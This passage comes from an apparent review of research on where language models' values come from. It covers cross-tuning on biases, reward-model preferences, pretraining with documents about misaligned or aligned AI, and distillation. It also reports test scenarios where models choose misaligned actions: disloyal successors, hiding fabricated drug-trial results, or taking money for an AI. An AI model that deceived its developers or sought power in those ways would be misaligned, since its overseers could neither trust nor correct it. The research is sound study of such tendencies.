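### The arithmetic for one bias

The cross-tuning study by Itzhak and colleagues can serve as a worked example because it reports scores for individual training runs. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model, on two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists largely of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan contains more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

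One of the biases they measured is the halo effect, the tendency to let one good trait influence the judgement of everything else. The score compares a model's answers to a prompt that contains the biasing detail with its answers to a matched prompt that doesn't. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

| | Tulu-2, three seeds | Tulu-2 mean | Flan, three seeds | Flan mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
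| OLMo-7B | 0.35, 0.22, 0.35 | 0.307 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.14 | 0.117 |
| T5-11B | 0.07, −0.02, −0.03 | 0.007 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 | 0.110 |

- **Base effect.** The OLMo models average 0.212 and the T5 models 0.058, a gap of 0.153.
- **Dataset effect.** The Tulu-2 models average 0.157 and the Flan models 0.113, a gap of 0.043.
- **Interaction.** Training on Tulu-2 instead of Flan raises OLMo's score by 0.190 and lowers T5's by 0.103. The difference between these two changes is 0.293.

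The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination with different seeds is 0.058. The base and dataset gaps each compare two averages of six runs, so their standard error is 0.058 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.034. The interaction combines four averages of three runs each, so its standard error is 0.058 × √(4/3) = 0.067. The base gap and the interaction are both more than four standard errors from zero, while the dataset gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

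The dataset does matter. It clearly changed OLMo's halo effect and probably changed T5's, but in opposite directions, so neither change shows in the average.

The halo effect is one of the clearest interactions in the study, but other biases show different patterns. For the framing effect, where irrelevant wording changes a decision, the base gap is 0.38 and the dataset gap is 0.04. For loss aversion, the base gap is 0.02 and the dataset gap is 0.24, with higher scores after Tulu-2. An investigator who measured only one of these biases could have reported that only the base model matters, or only the dataset.

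### Clustering 32 biases

Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases in each of their twelve models, which gave each model a profile of 32 scores. They also built a more detailed profile of 6,000 scores for each model by scoring 30 of the biases in each of 200 workplace scenarios. They then grouped the models once by base model and once by dataset, and checked which grouping put similar profiles together.

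Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is the average of s over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when models are as close to the other group as to their own.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
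|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Best groups found by an algorithm (K-means) | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model beat at least 95% of 100 random shuffles for both profiles, while grouping by dataset did so only for the detailed one. K-means, given no information about how the models were trained, sorted the detailed profiles by base model with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

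However, a silhouette of 0.104 is low. The average distance between two models was 1.18 if they shared a base model and 1.33 if they didn't. To see what else separated the models, we can repeat the halo-effect calculation for every bias and add up the squared effects.

| Source | Share of variance | Share after correcting for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 13% |
| Dataset | 13% | 6% |
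| Interaction | 11% | 4% |
| Seeds | 56% | 77% |

The correction is needed because averaging a few runs leaves some noise, which inflates each of the first three shares by about 7 points. After the correction, the base model accounts for about twice as much variance as the dataset, but this ratio depends heavily on which biases are included. Without the framing effect, the two are nearly equal, and without negativity bias, the base model accounts for more than five times as much. The study is reasonable evidence that the base model mattered more than the dataset for these biases, but it doesn't establish how much more. Most of the difference between any two of the models came from the seed.

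The base models showed almost no belief bias (the habit of judging a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable), although "Planted in pretraining" may suggest that they already had the biases. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 scored 0.08 and 0.10. OLMo's score fell and T5's rose with both datasets. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. But the base models may have answered too erratically to show any bias, which would also produce scores near zero.

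As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had made by full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset, similar to the earlier results.

Grouping the models by base model also groups them by who did the post-training, which weakens this check. DICE made all three Mistral models, while Ai2 and the Vicuna team made the three Llama models. Six models are also too few for a convincing shuffle test.

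### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

The most detailed evidence about values comes from reward models, which developers usually make by training an existing language model on people's choices between responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

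The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "love", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

Across all ten reward models, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variance in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. But when the researchers added other factors, including each model's place on a leaderboard of reward models, the effect of the base model was no longer clearly different from zero. The analysis can't separate the effect of leaderboard rank from that of the base model, because the two overlap in this sample. The three highest-ranked models were all Gemma and the next six were all Llama.

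*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, looked for the same difference in a wider set of words. It used a psychological dictionary of agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("family", "friends"). It put 54 versions of the question to the ten reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

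When ranking words as the best thing, Llama reward models placed agency words higher, and Gemma reward models placed communion words higher. The average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama reward models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

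The questions about the worst thing control for the possibility that a reward model might simply give high scores to words its base model finds likely. The earlier study found signs of this, since common words tended to score higher. For words about agency and communion, the pattern reversed when the question changed from the best thing to the worst, as it should if the reward model values one more than the other. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the pattern didn't reverse. Llama reward models ranked authority words higher than Gemma ones did as both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a preference for the words than for authority.

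Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The difference appeared in both the base and post-trained versions, so it existed before either company's post-training.

They also compared post-trained models across the whole vocabulary. If p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a token, the score is

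½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would use from dominating the list, and the second measures how much more likely Llama is than Gemma to use a token. "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

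### How much preference data closes the gap

To control the training, Christian and colleagues made their own reward models from the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. On Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training, as Llama came to reward words such as "families" more and Gemma came to reward words such as "choice" more, and then stayed about the same.

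They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and with about 100,000 pairs, the Llama and Gemma reward models largely agreed on the two kinds of words. Every run made two passes through its data, so the largest run also had about eight times as many training steps as the smallest. The extra steps may also have helped narrow the gap.

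The result did not extend to a third base model. Reward models made from Qwen2.5 3B preferred communion even more than those made from Gemma. The gap between Qwen and Llama didn't narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened. Even with the largest dataset, the Qwen models still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models.

A large gap also remained between two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the model's original ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the original preferences too. These models therefore don't show that 630,000 pairs are too few to close the gap under ordinary training.

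Llama and Gemma, which come from different companies, started with different preferences and became more alike after learning from the same comparisons. This narrowing matters as much as the remaining gap for explaining why models agree. Olmo 3 Think's preference data covered 200,000 prompts, about twice the number of pairs used to train Llama and Gemma here. But the test covered only one-word answers and small reward models. Nobody in the study trained an assistant with these reward models to see whether it would talk more about love or freedom.

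### Base model, feedback data and training method

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) crossed two starting models (the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two training methods (DPO and PPO), which made eight runs.

They measured how a model weighs honesty against kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model chooses among eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". A formula from research on human politeness gives each reply a utility:

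U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf is how well the reply conveys the true rating, U_soc is how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre is how well it presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The model should choose replies with higher utility more often. The researchers estimated the weights ω from the model's choices at successive checkpoints.

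Qwen put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than Llama did, with both datasets and both methods. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information in both models, while HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, led to more weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the change came in the first quarter of preference training, and the two models did not converge. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback data or the method.

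The results were different for another measure from the model of politeness, the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, where 1 is pure honesty. PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about 0.7. With DPO, Qwen rose almost to 1 on either dataset, while Llama stayed more balanced. At least for this measure, whether Qwen and Llama still differed after training depended on the training method.

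The PPO runs were also a weak test of the preference data because they all used the same ready-made reward model, which had been trained on parts of both datasets. The two datasets could still differ in their prompts and in the responses used for an initial round of SFT, but the model was not trained directly on their preference labels. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the shared reward model, the single pass through the data and the SFT round may all have reduced the differences they could find.

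### Ways the design can favour the base model

**Light fine-tuning** is the most obvious reason the base model may explain most of the differences between models. Before any fine-tuning, all copies of a base model are identical, so the base model explains every difference. A short or gentle training run may not reduce that share much. Murthy and colleagues, for example, ran DPO at one-twentieth of the learning rate that Bhatia and colleagues used to change models' stances on immigration with DPO. A factorial study should therefore report results at several amounts of training, as Christian and colleagues did.

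**Low-rank adapters** can have a similar effect. Itzhak and colleagues and Christian and colleagues both saved computing power with a method called LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the update. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, which Christian and colleagues used, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead, or 1.6% as many. At rank 512, the highest Itzhak and colleagues tried, it trains 25% as many.

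*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA at commonly used low ranks learned substantially less than full fine-tuning, but that high ranks could match it on instruction data. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the two methods change a model's weights differently, and that after training on a single task, LoRA forgets less of what the model already knew. In a cross-tuning study, forgetting less biases the result towards the base model.

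Itzhak and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the MMLU exam, and their models recovered at least 85% of the original developers' improvement. The biases carried over less well. The table compares Google's original Flan-T5 with their T5 models, which were trained on a reduced version of the same data, with 350,000 examples instead of 15 million.

| | Original Flan-T5 | T5 with LoRA and reduced Flan, mean of three seeds |
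|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Favouring one's own group | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Preferring the status quo | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.50 | 0.10 |

These are among the largest differences. Across all the biases, the correlation between the original and retrained models was 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo. The original model comes from a single run and may be unusual, but full training on all of Flan seems able to move T5 much further than the cross-tuning experiment did. An investigator should check that the fine-tuning reproduces the original model's values as well as its exam results.

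**Testing too few base models** makes it hard to generalize. Suppose base models and datasets matter equally for some value score, across all base models and datasets. An investigator who picks two of each at random will find a squared base effect at least twice the squared dataset effect 39% of the time, assuming normally distributed effects and no noise. More seeds don't help, because they only measure the same two base models more precisely.

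**Unequal contrasts** are a related problem, because the base models differ more than the datasets do. OLMo and T5 differ in pretraining text, architecture, size and age. Their fine-tuning also used different batch sizes and numbers of steps, so OLMo was trained on about 700,000 examples and T5 on about a million. Tulu-2 and Flan are both general instruction datasets, and Tulu-2 includes some examples from Flan as well as from ShareGPT. It isn't surprising that the choice of base model had the larger effect. Calling this an effect of "pretraining" is also too narrow, since the architecture could be responsible.

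Investigators can choose datasets that differ in the property they want to study and match them on everything else. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) adapted the same base models separately to political articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia. It used only the 52,304 articles that appear in both, with identical rank-16 adapters, so the topics and the amount of adaptation couldn't explain a difference between the two versions of a model.

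**Starting from post-trained models** mixes the effects of the developer's post-training into the measured effect of the base model. Murthy and colleagues' Llama had already been through Meta's post-training and their Qwen through Alibaba's, so a lasting difference between them could come from either company's pretraining or its post-training. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained have the same problem, although the word probabilities in the original base models make pretraining a likely source of at least part of the gap. Repeating their experiment from those base models would test this.

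### Why SFT data had such large effects elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that training the same base model on WildChat or Alpaca quickly produced different stances on immigration. In their factorial experiment, they trained every base model on both datasets, updating all the weights for three passes through the data. They did not estimate the effect of the base model, but the dataset effect had the same direction in Llama and Qwen models.

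The stronger training is one likely reason. Another is that the datasets contained the behaviour the researchers measured. The relevant WildChat examples were mostly neutral, so the models had a consistent pattern to imitate. Flan and Tulu-2 weren't written to teach the halo effect or belief bias, and any training signal they contain about these biases is probably weak and mixed. When the data don't clearly show how to behave, the model has to generalize from what it already knows, which depends on the base model.

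Murthy and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since each dataset pushed both models towards the qualities it was meant to reward. Loss aversion may be a counterexample, because the choice between Tulu-2 and Flan had a large effect on it even though neither dataset is about gambling. Checking this would require searching both datasets for relevant examples.

The studies also use different comparisons. Suppose two base models choose lower poverty over the $500,000 in 50% and 60% of tries. Both developers' datasets show a modest assistant, and the four combinations give these invented results:

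| | Before fine-tuning | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| Base model B | 60% | 90% | 92% |

Among the four fine-tuned models, scores differ by 10 points between base models and by 2 points between datasets, so a clustering test would attribute the models' shared values to the base model. Comparing each model with its own score before fine-tuning shows that fine-tuning added 30 to 32 points. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second measures the shift that all four models share, because that shift cancels out when the fine-tuned models are compared with each other.

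Adding the untrained models to the table takes little work. But testing whether the content of the datasets caused the shift also requires a control dataset that teaches the assistant format without expressing any attitude to money.

No published cross-tuning study has done this for rankings of outcomes like those behind utility convergence, partly because it takes so much compute. Itzhak and colleagues' runs took about five days each for OLMo and ten for T5 on four GPUs, or about 90 days for all twelve if run one after another. Crossing four base models with four datasets, with three seeds for each pair, would take 48 runs.

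## Changing the pretraining data

Cross-tuning can show that two base models lead to different values, but not which difference between the models is the cause. The most direct way to test the effect of the pretraining text is to pretrain two otherwise identical models on different corpora, give both the same post-training and compare their value profiles.

These experiments are expensive, so researchers use small models, usually with one run per corpus, or change only the text near the end of base training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) spent about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000, on each of the main 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining*. At the same price per GPU hour, the 47 days of training for the Olmo 3 32B base model would cost up to about $2 million, and an experiment needs at least two such models.

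### Text about how AI systems behave

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A base model may learn from them how an AI behaves, and imitate that behavior when a prompt casts it as an AI. Such text could affect answers to the poverty question, since that question is about whether an AI would take money for itself.

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of the same model on about 550 billion tokens each:

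- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, followed by a standard mid-training mix.
- **Filtered:** the same sources without documents that matched a blocklist of terms related to AI. The blocklist caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeats of the remaining documents took its place.
- **Misaligned AI added:** unfiltered text plus about 1% of model-written documents in which an AI acts against its developers' wishes.
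- **Aligned AI added:** unfiltered text plus about 1% of model-written documents in which an AI faces similar temptations and acts well.

The main test has 2,671 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and other sources on AI safety. Each question offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Every question appears in eight formats, which cover both orders of the options.

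They then applied the same SFT and DPO to all four versions, using Olmo 3's data. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The last three columns differ in the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "AI assistant" prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
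|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The share of an effect that survives post-training is

survival = (gap between two versions after post-training) / (gap between them before)

Adding documents about aligned AI lowered the base model's score by 35.5 points compared with training on unfiltered text. After post-training, 61% of that gap (21.7 points) remained without a system prompt, and 81% remained with the "AI assistant" prompt. The 81% figure is arguably fairer, because the base models' prompts also began with a statement that the model was an AI.

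Filtering had a smaller effect, but it matters more for explaining why released models agree, because it tests the effect of text that was already on the web. It lowered the base model's score by 13.8 points, and 30% to 70% of that difference remained after post-training, depending on the system prompt. If two companies trained on the web, one with this filter and one without, their assistants might end up 4 to 10 points apart on these questions. Some of that gap may reflect inconsistent answers. The unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose an option because of its position, which pulls a score towards 50% when researchers average over both orders.

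The documents about misaligned AI raised the base model's score by 6 points, but after post-training that model scored 8 points lower than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. When they added such documents only in the last 1% of base training, the base model's score rose to 73.5% and was still 45.7% after post-training. So the same kind of text could make the finished assistant better or worse, depending on when it entered training.

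The experiment provides only limited evidence about ordinary corpora. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents on each side for every test question, a far higher concentration than on the web. The documents about aligned AI worked almost as well on 1,503 further questions for which nobody had written documents, lowering the base model's score from 39.6% to 5.9%. But they barely changed its answers on a test of five broad personality traits, so their effect was fairly narrow.

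Language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the added documents, so the experiment partly tests the influence of teacher models. But the same models wrote about both kinds of AI, so the large difference between the two versions probably comes from what the documents describe.

The remaining effect might also shrink under a developer's full training. Olmo 3's safety data mostly concern harmful requests from users, while the test covers deception and power-seeking by the AI. The finished Olmo 3 7B scored 15.2% without a system prompt, close to the version trained with added documents about aligned AI. A low score in a released model is therefore not evidence that its developer added such documents.

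### A difference that grew during post-training

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (August 2026) reported the opposite pattern in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, with a difference that was small after pretraining and large after post-training. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and had a Qwen model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents in light of those principles. A marker for the assistant's turn preceded each reflection. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

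The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with reflections throughout pretraining, only in mid-training, in both stages or in neither. A fifth model had no reflections and didn't learn from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful. All five then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the Qwen model had again written the assistant's side, following the same constitution.

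One test used moral dilemmas that neither training stage had targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can report or hide them. The score was the share of dilemmas in which the model picked a risky action, such as hiding the results. In another test, the model had to pick which of four answers complied with the constitution.

| Advantage of reflections throughout over no reflections | End of pretraining | After SFT |
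|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in the dilemmas | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |
| More answers that comply with the constitution | 2.8 points | 11.5 points |

The pretraining text and the post-training data interact, so survival in the dilemmas would be 650%, which makes no sense as a share. Minder and colleagues confirmed the interaction by repeating SFT with the same prompts but the original answers from public datasets. The reflections gave a clear advantage in the dilemmas only when the SFT answers matched them in content and style.

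Testing only the base models would have suggested that the reflections had almost no effect. But the effect may have grown after post-training partly because the two tests differed. Minder and colleagues gave the base models plain text, apparently without the marker that had preceded every reflection, and gave the finished models a chat format that included it. The base models may already have had the values but expressed them only after the marker. Putting the marker before the base models' answers would show how much of the effect was already there before post-training.

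Another experiment gives more direct evidence that some content came from pretraining. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then counted how often the finished model cited it. The model with early reflections still cited the article at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never did. The model can't have learned to cite the article from SFT, although citing a principle is weaker evidence of a value than acting on it.

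Minder and colleagues also used the models' choices to rank 16 values, then compared the rankings with those of six released models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Their measure of agreement gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The model with reflections in both stages scored 0.69, compared with 0.51 expected by chance. Models without early reflections had the same SFT, but they put learning and creativity first and scored below chance.

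Ordinary web text and a modest amount of SFT weren't enough to produce the released models' ranking in a model of this size, but training on text written to express an assistant's values moved a model towards it. Because the Qwen model wrote every reflection, it's unclear whether the match came from the constitution or from the Qwen model's own values. Having people or another company's model write reflections from the same constitution would help separate the two.

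The effect also depended on scale. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage in the dilemmas after SFT was only 2.2 points, and all five versions ranked the values similarly. Model size and the amount of training text increased together, so it is unclear which mattered.

Reflections added only in mid-training did not reduce risky choices, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI worked even when added in the last 1% of base training. This may be because the documents, unlike the reflections, described situations like the ones in the test.

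### Compassion after helpfulness and coding training

Post-training can presumably erase a value from an earlier stage as well as strengthen one. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic documents expressing compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned copies on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness (from the Dolly dataset) or programming (from Magicoder).

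The compassion test has 30 English questions, and a judge model scores how well each answer considers animals. One question comes from a rancher who wants to control wild horses. The model scored 60.2% before post-training, 35.7% after training on the helpfulness data and 65.2% after training on the coding data. The difference between 60.2% and 65.2% is not significant.

Reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts lowered the score to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts. The coding data preserved the score under SFT but not under reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so the prompts may not explain the gap between their scores.

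Seawell and colleagues argue that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve judgements about what to say to people, while programming draws on separate skills. A simpler possibility is that training on Dolly made the model worse at answering questions in general. The model's score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22% after training on Dolly and rose to 78% after training on Magicoder.

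A broader test of moral reasoning was inconclusive. In one run, the coding model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness model on 67 English questions. In another run, which also included Malay and Hindi questions, the gap on the English ones was only 2.8 points.

The experiment also lacks a copy of Llama trained without the compassion documents. Without one, researchers can't calculate how much of the documents' effect survived post-training, because ordinary Llama might also score around 60%, or reach 65% after the same coding data. The experiment does show that post-training data can greatly change how much compassion Llama expresses. To show that coding data preserve what the documents taught, the researchers would have to give both versions of Llama the same post-training.

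### A model that never saw the web

These experiments change a small part of a modern corpus. Replacing nearly all of it would be a much stronger test of whether shared values depend on the web. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computing power.

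Levine and colleagues point out that today's models are all related through the web, whether they trained on it directly or learned from other models that did. Talkie's base model has neither connection, apart from any modern text that slipped into its corpus. Comparing the twins' values would test whether web text, including chatbot text, is necessary for a shared value.

If the twins, after the same post-training, made the same choices about as often as two modern models do, neither the web nor chatbots would be necessary for that agreement. If talkie differed, the pretraining text would matter, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the cause was the opinions of the period, the kinds of documents or the presence of text written by language models. A third model, trained on recent books or on web pages from before ChatGPT, would help separate these possible causes.

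The questions would also need to change. Training on 1930s text would give a model little basis for interpreting an outcome in which an AI receives $500,000, and the sum was worth far more then. An investigator could instead ask about a named person receiving money, and leave out outcomes that nobody in 1930 would have understood.

Levine and colleagues compared the twins' capabilities but not their values. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Similarly, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well talkie and other historical models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. One of these models is TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. Comparing the values of such models could show whether separate developers who avoid web text also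 end up with models that share values.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study of how talking to talkie changes people's views of the past, comes closest to comparing values. The researchers had talkie's chat version and GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about moral questions, mostly adapted from old opinion polls. Talkie completed the sentences about the death penalty for murder and spanking children with "justifiable", and the one about interracial marriage with "unsuccessful".

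These answers suggest that talkie retained some attitudes of its period, but they don't measure its values. The researchers picked one answer per sentence, partly because it was clear, short and possible to guess. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size, post-training, style and readiness to refuse. Yakura and colleagues warn that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff date. The twin comes closest, but they didn't use it.

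Talkie's chat version is also a poor choice for this test because modern models helped train it, so any value it shares with Claude could have come from Claude. Levine and colleagues began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers for preference optimization, and finished with SFT on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour. An earlier, smaller version answered in lists after this training, like a modern chatbot.

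A fair comparison would therefore start from the two base models. The official talkie-lm collection includes both, but lists a chat version only for talkie. An investigator would have to post-train both on the same data, ideally examples written by people.

Even the base models aren't perfectly matched. Scanned text from old pages contains many errors. In the researchers' tests, training on uncorrected machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Noisier training text could make talkie's answers less consistent and so lower its measured similarity to the twin. Some later facts also got into the training data, as shown by talkie's knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

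### Why one run per corpus is weak evidence

Tice and colleagues pretrained only one model on each corpus because of the cost. Their error bars show variation across eight ways of asking the questions, while those of Minder and colleagues show variation from the choice of questions. Neither set includes variation between pretraining runs with different seeds.

Those differences can be large and hard to see before fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), Yang and Park pretrained 278 tiny models on relations between cities on a map, such as distances. The models differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them all to compute angles between lines joining cities in the same part of the world, and tested them on lines from different parts.

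The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Repeating the fine-tuning with 14 seeds for each of seven pretrained models usually changed the result much less than changing the pretraining seed did.

This experiment measured generalization on a geometry task, not values, and used models thousands of times smaller than those of Tice and colleagues. Yang and Park also confirmed in Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters that copying internal representations from a strong run to a weak one improves generalization, but they didn't measure the spread over hundreds of runs of these models. The size of the variation may be different for values, but the warning still applies, because two base models can look equally good after pretraining and respond differently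 to the same post-training.

The table shows how much seed variation would undermine each result. It gives the standard deviation between runs at which each gap would be only two standard errors from zero. With one run per corpus, the standard error of a gap is again √2 times that standard deviation.

| Comparison after post-training | Gap | Seed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI added, against unfiltered | 21.7 points | 7.7 points |
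| Reflections throughout, against none | 18.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Misaligned AI added, against unfiltered | 8.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Filtered, against unfiltered | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |

Yahia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.21 points for stereotype scores in a small base model. If the scores here varied about that much, the filtering result would be borderline, and the other three would probably not be due to chance. But nobody has measured the variation for these tests after post-training, so the surprising improvement from documents about misaligned AI could still be due to chance in a single run.

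Branching from a shared checkpoint avoids part of the problem, because both versions then have the same pretraining seed. Tice and colleagues did this by training their unfiltered base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. After post-training, it scored 15.2%, compared with 34.9% for the model without the extra training. This makes the effect of those documents more convincing, although a model trained on another billion tokens of ordinary text would have been a better control. Branching can't test the effect of text seen early in pretraining, where Minder and colleagues found the largest effects.

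Repeating only the post-training takes even less compute, but it misses variation between pretraining runs. Itzhak and colleagues' cross-tuning experiment has this limitation, so some of what they attribute to pretraining could be specific to one pretraining run of OLMo and one of T5.

Comparing two corpora with three complete runs on each would cost about $210,000 for models of the size Tice and colleagues used. Smaller models would make more runs affordable, but Minder and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models showed almost none of the effect that appeared at 3 billion parameters.

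## Testing what distillation passes on

Distillation is cheaper to test than pretraining, because an investigator can give an existing model a chosen value and train other models on its outputs. This experiment can show which values those models pick up, whereas looking for undocumented teachers can at best show that one released model learned from another.

### The experiment and its controls

1. **Make two teachers from the same model.** One learns the value, such as turning down the $500,000. The other, a control or placebo teacher, gets similar training that has nothing to do with the value.
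2. **Collect their outputs.** Both teachers answer the same prompts, and the investigator filters both sets of answers by the same rules.
3. **Train the students.** Copies of one student model learn from each teacher, with the same settings and several seeds.
4. **Compare the students.** The transfer is the difference between the two groups' scores on the value questions.

Without the control teacher, ordinary effects of fine-tuning would look like transfer. Suppose the student chooses lower poverty in 60% of tries before training, 80% after learning from the first teacher and 75% after learning from the control teacher. The value added to the first teacher accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point increase.

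In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In soft-label distillation, it learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every next token, and the text can come from elsewhere. For example, a teacher that tends to mention bears might continue "The children dressed up as" with "pirates" but give "bears" a probability of 4%. Only a soft-label student would be trained on that 4%, because the hard-label student's training text just contains "pirates". A company that trains on the output of a rival's chatbot usually gets only the text, but it can use the full probabilities of its own models.

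A value can reach the student through three channels. The teacher may state it outright, as when an assistant explains that it has no use for money. The teacher's answers to unrelated tasks, such as maths problems, may contain traces of it. The student may also pick it up from lists of numbers the teacher generates, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to words that never appear in the text.

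The first channel is ordinary SFT, which can change values, as the WildChat experiment showed. A developer can block it by deleting every answer that mentions the value. Transfer through the other two channels is harder to block, and researchers call it subliminal learning.

### Opinions passed on through task answers

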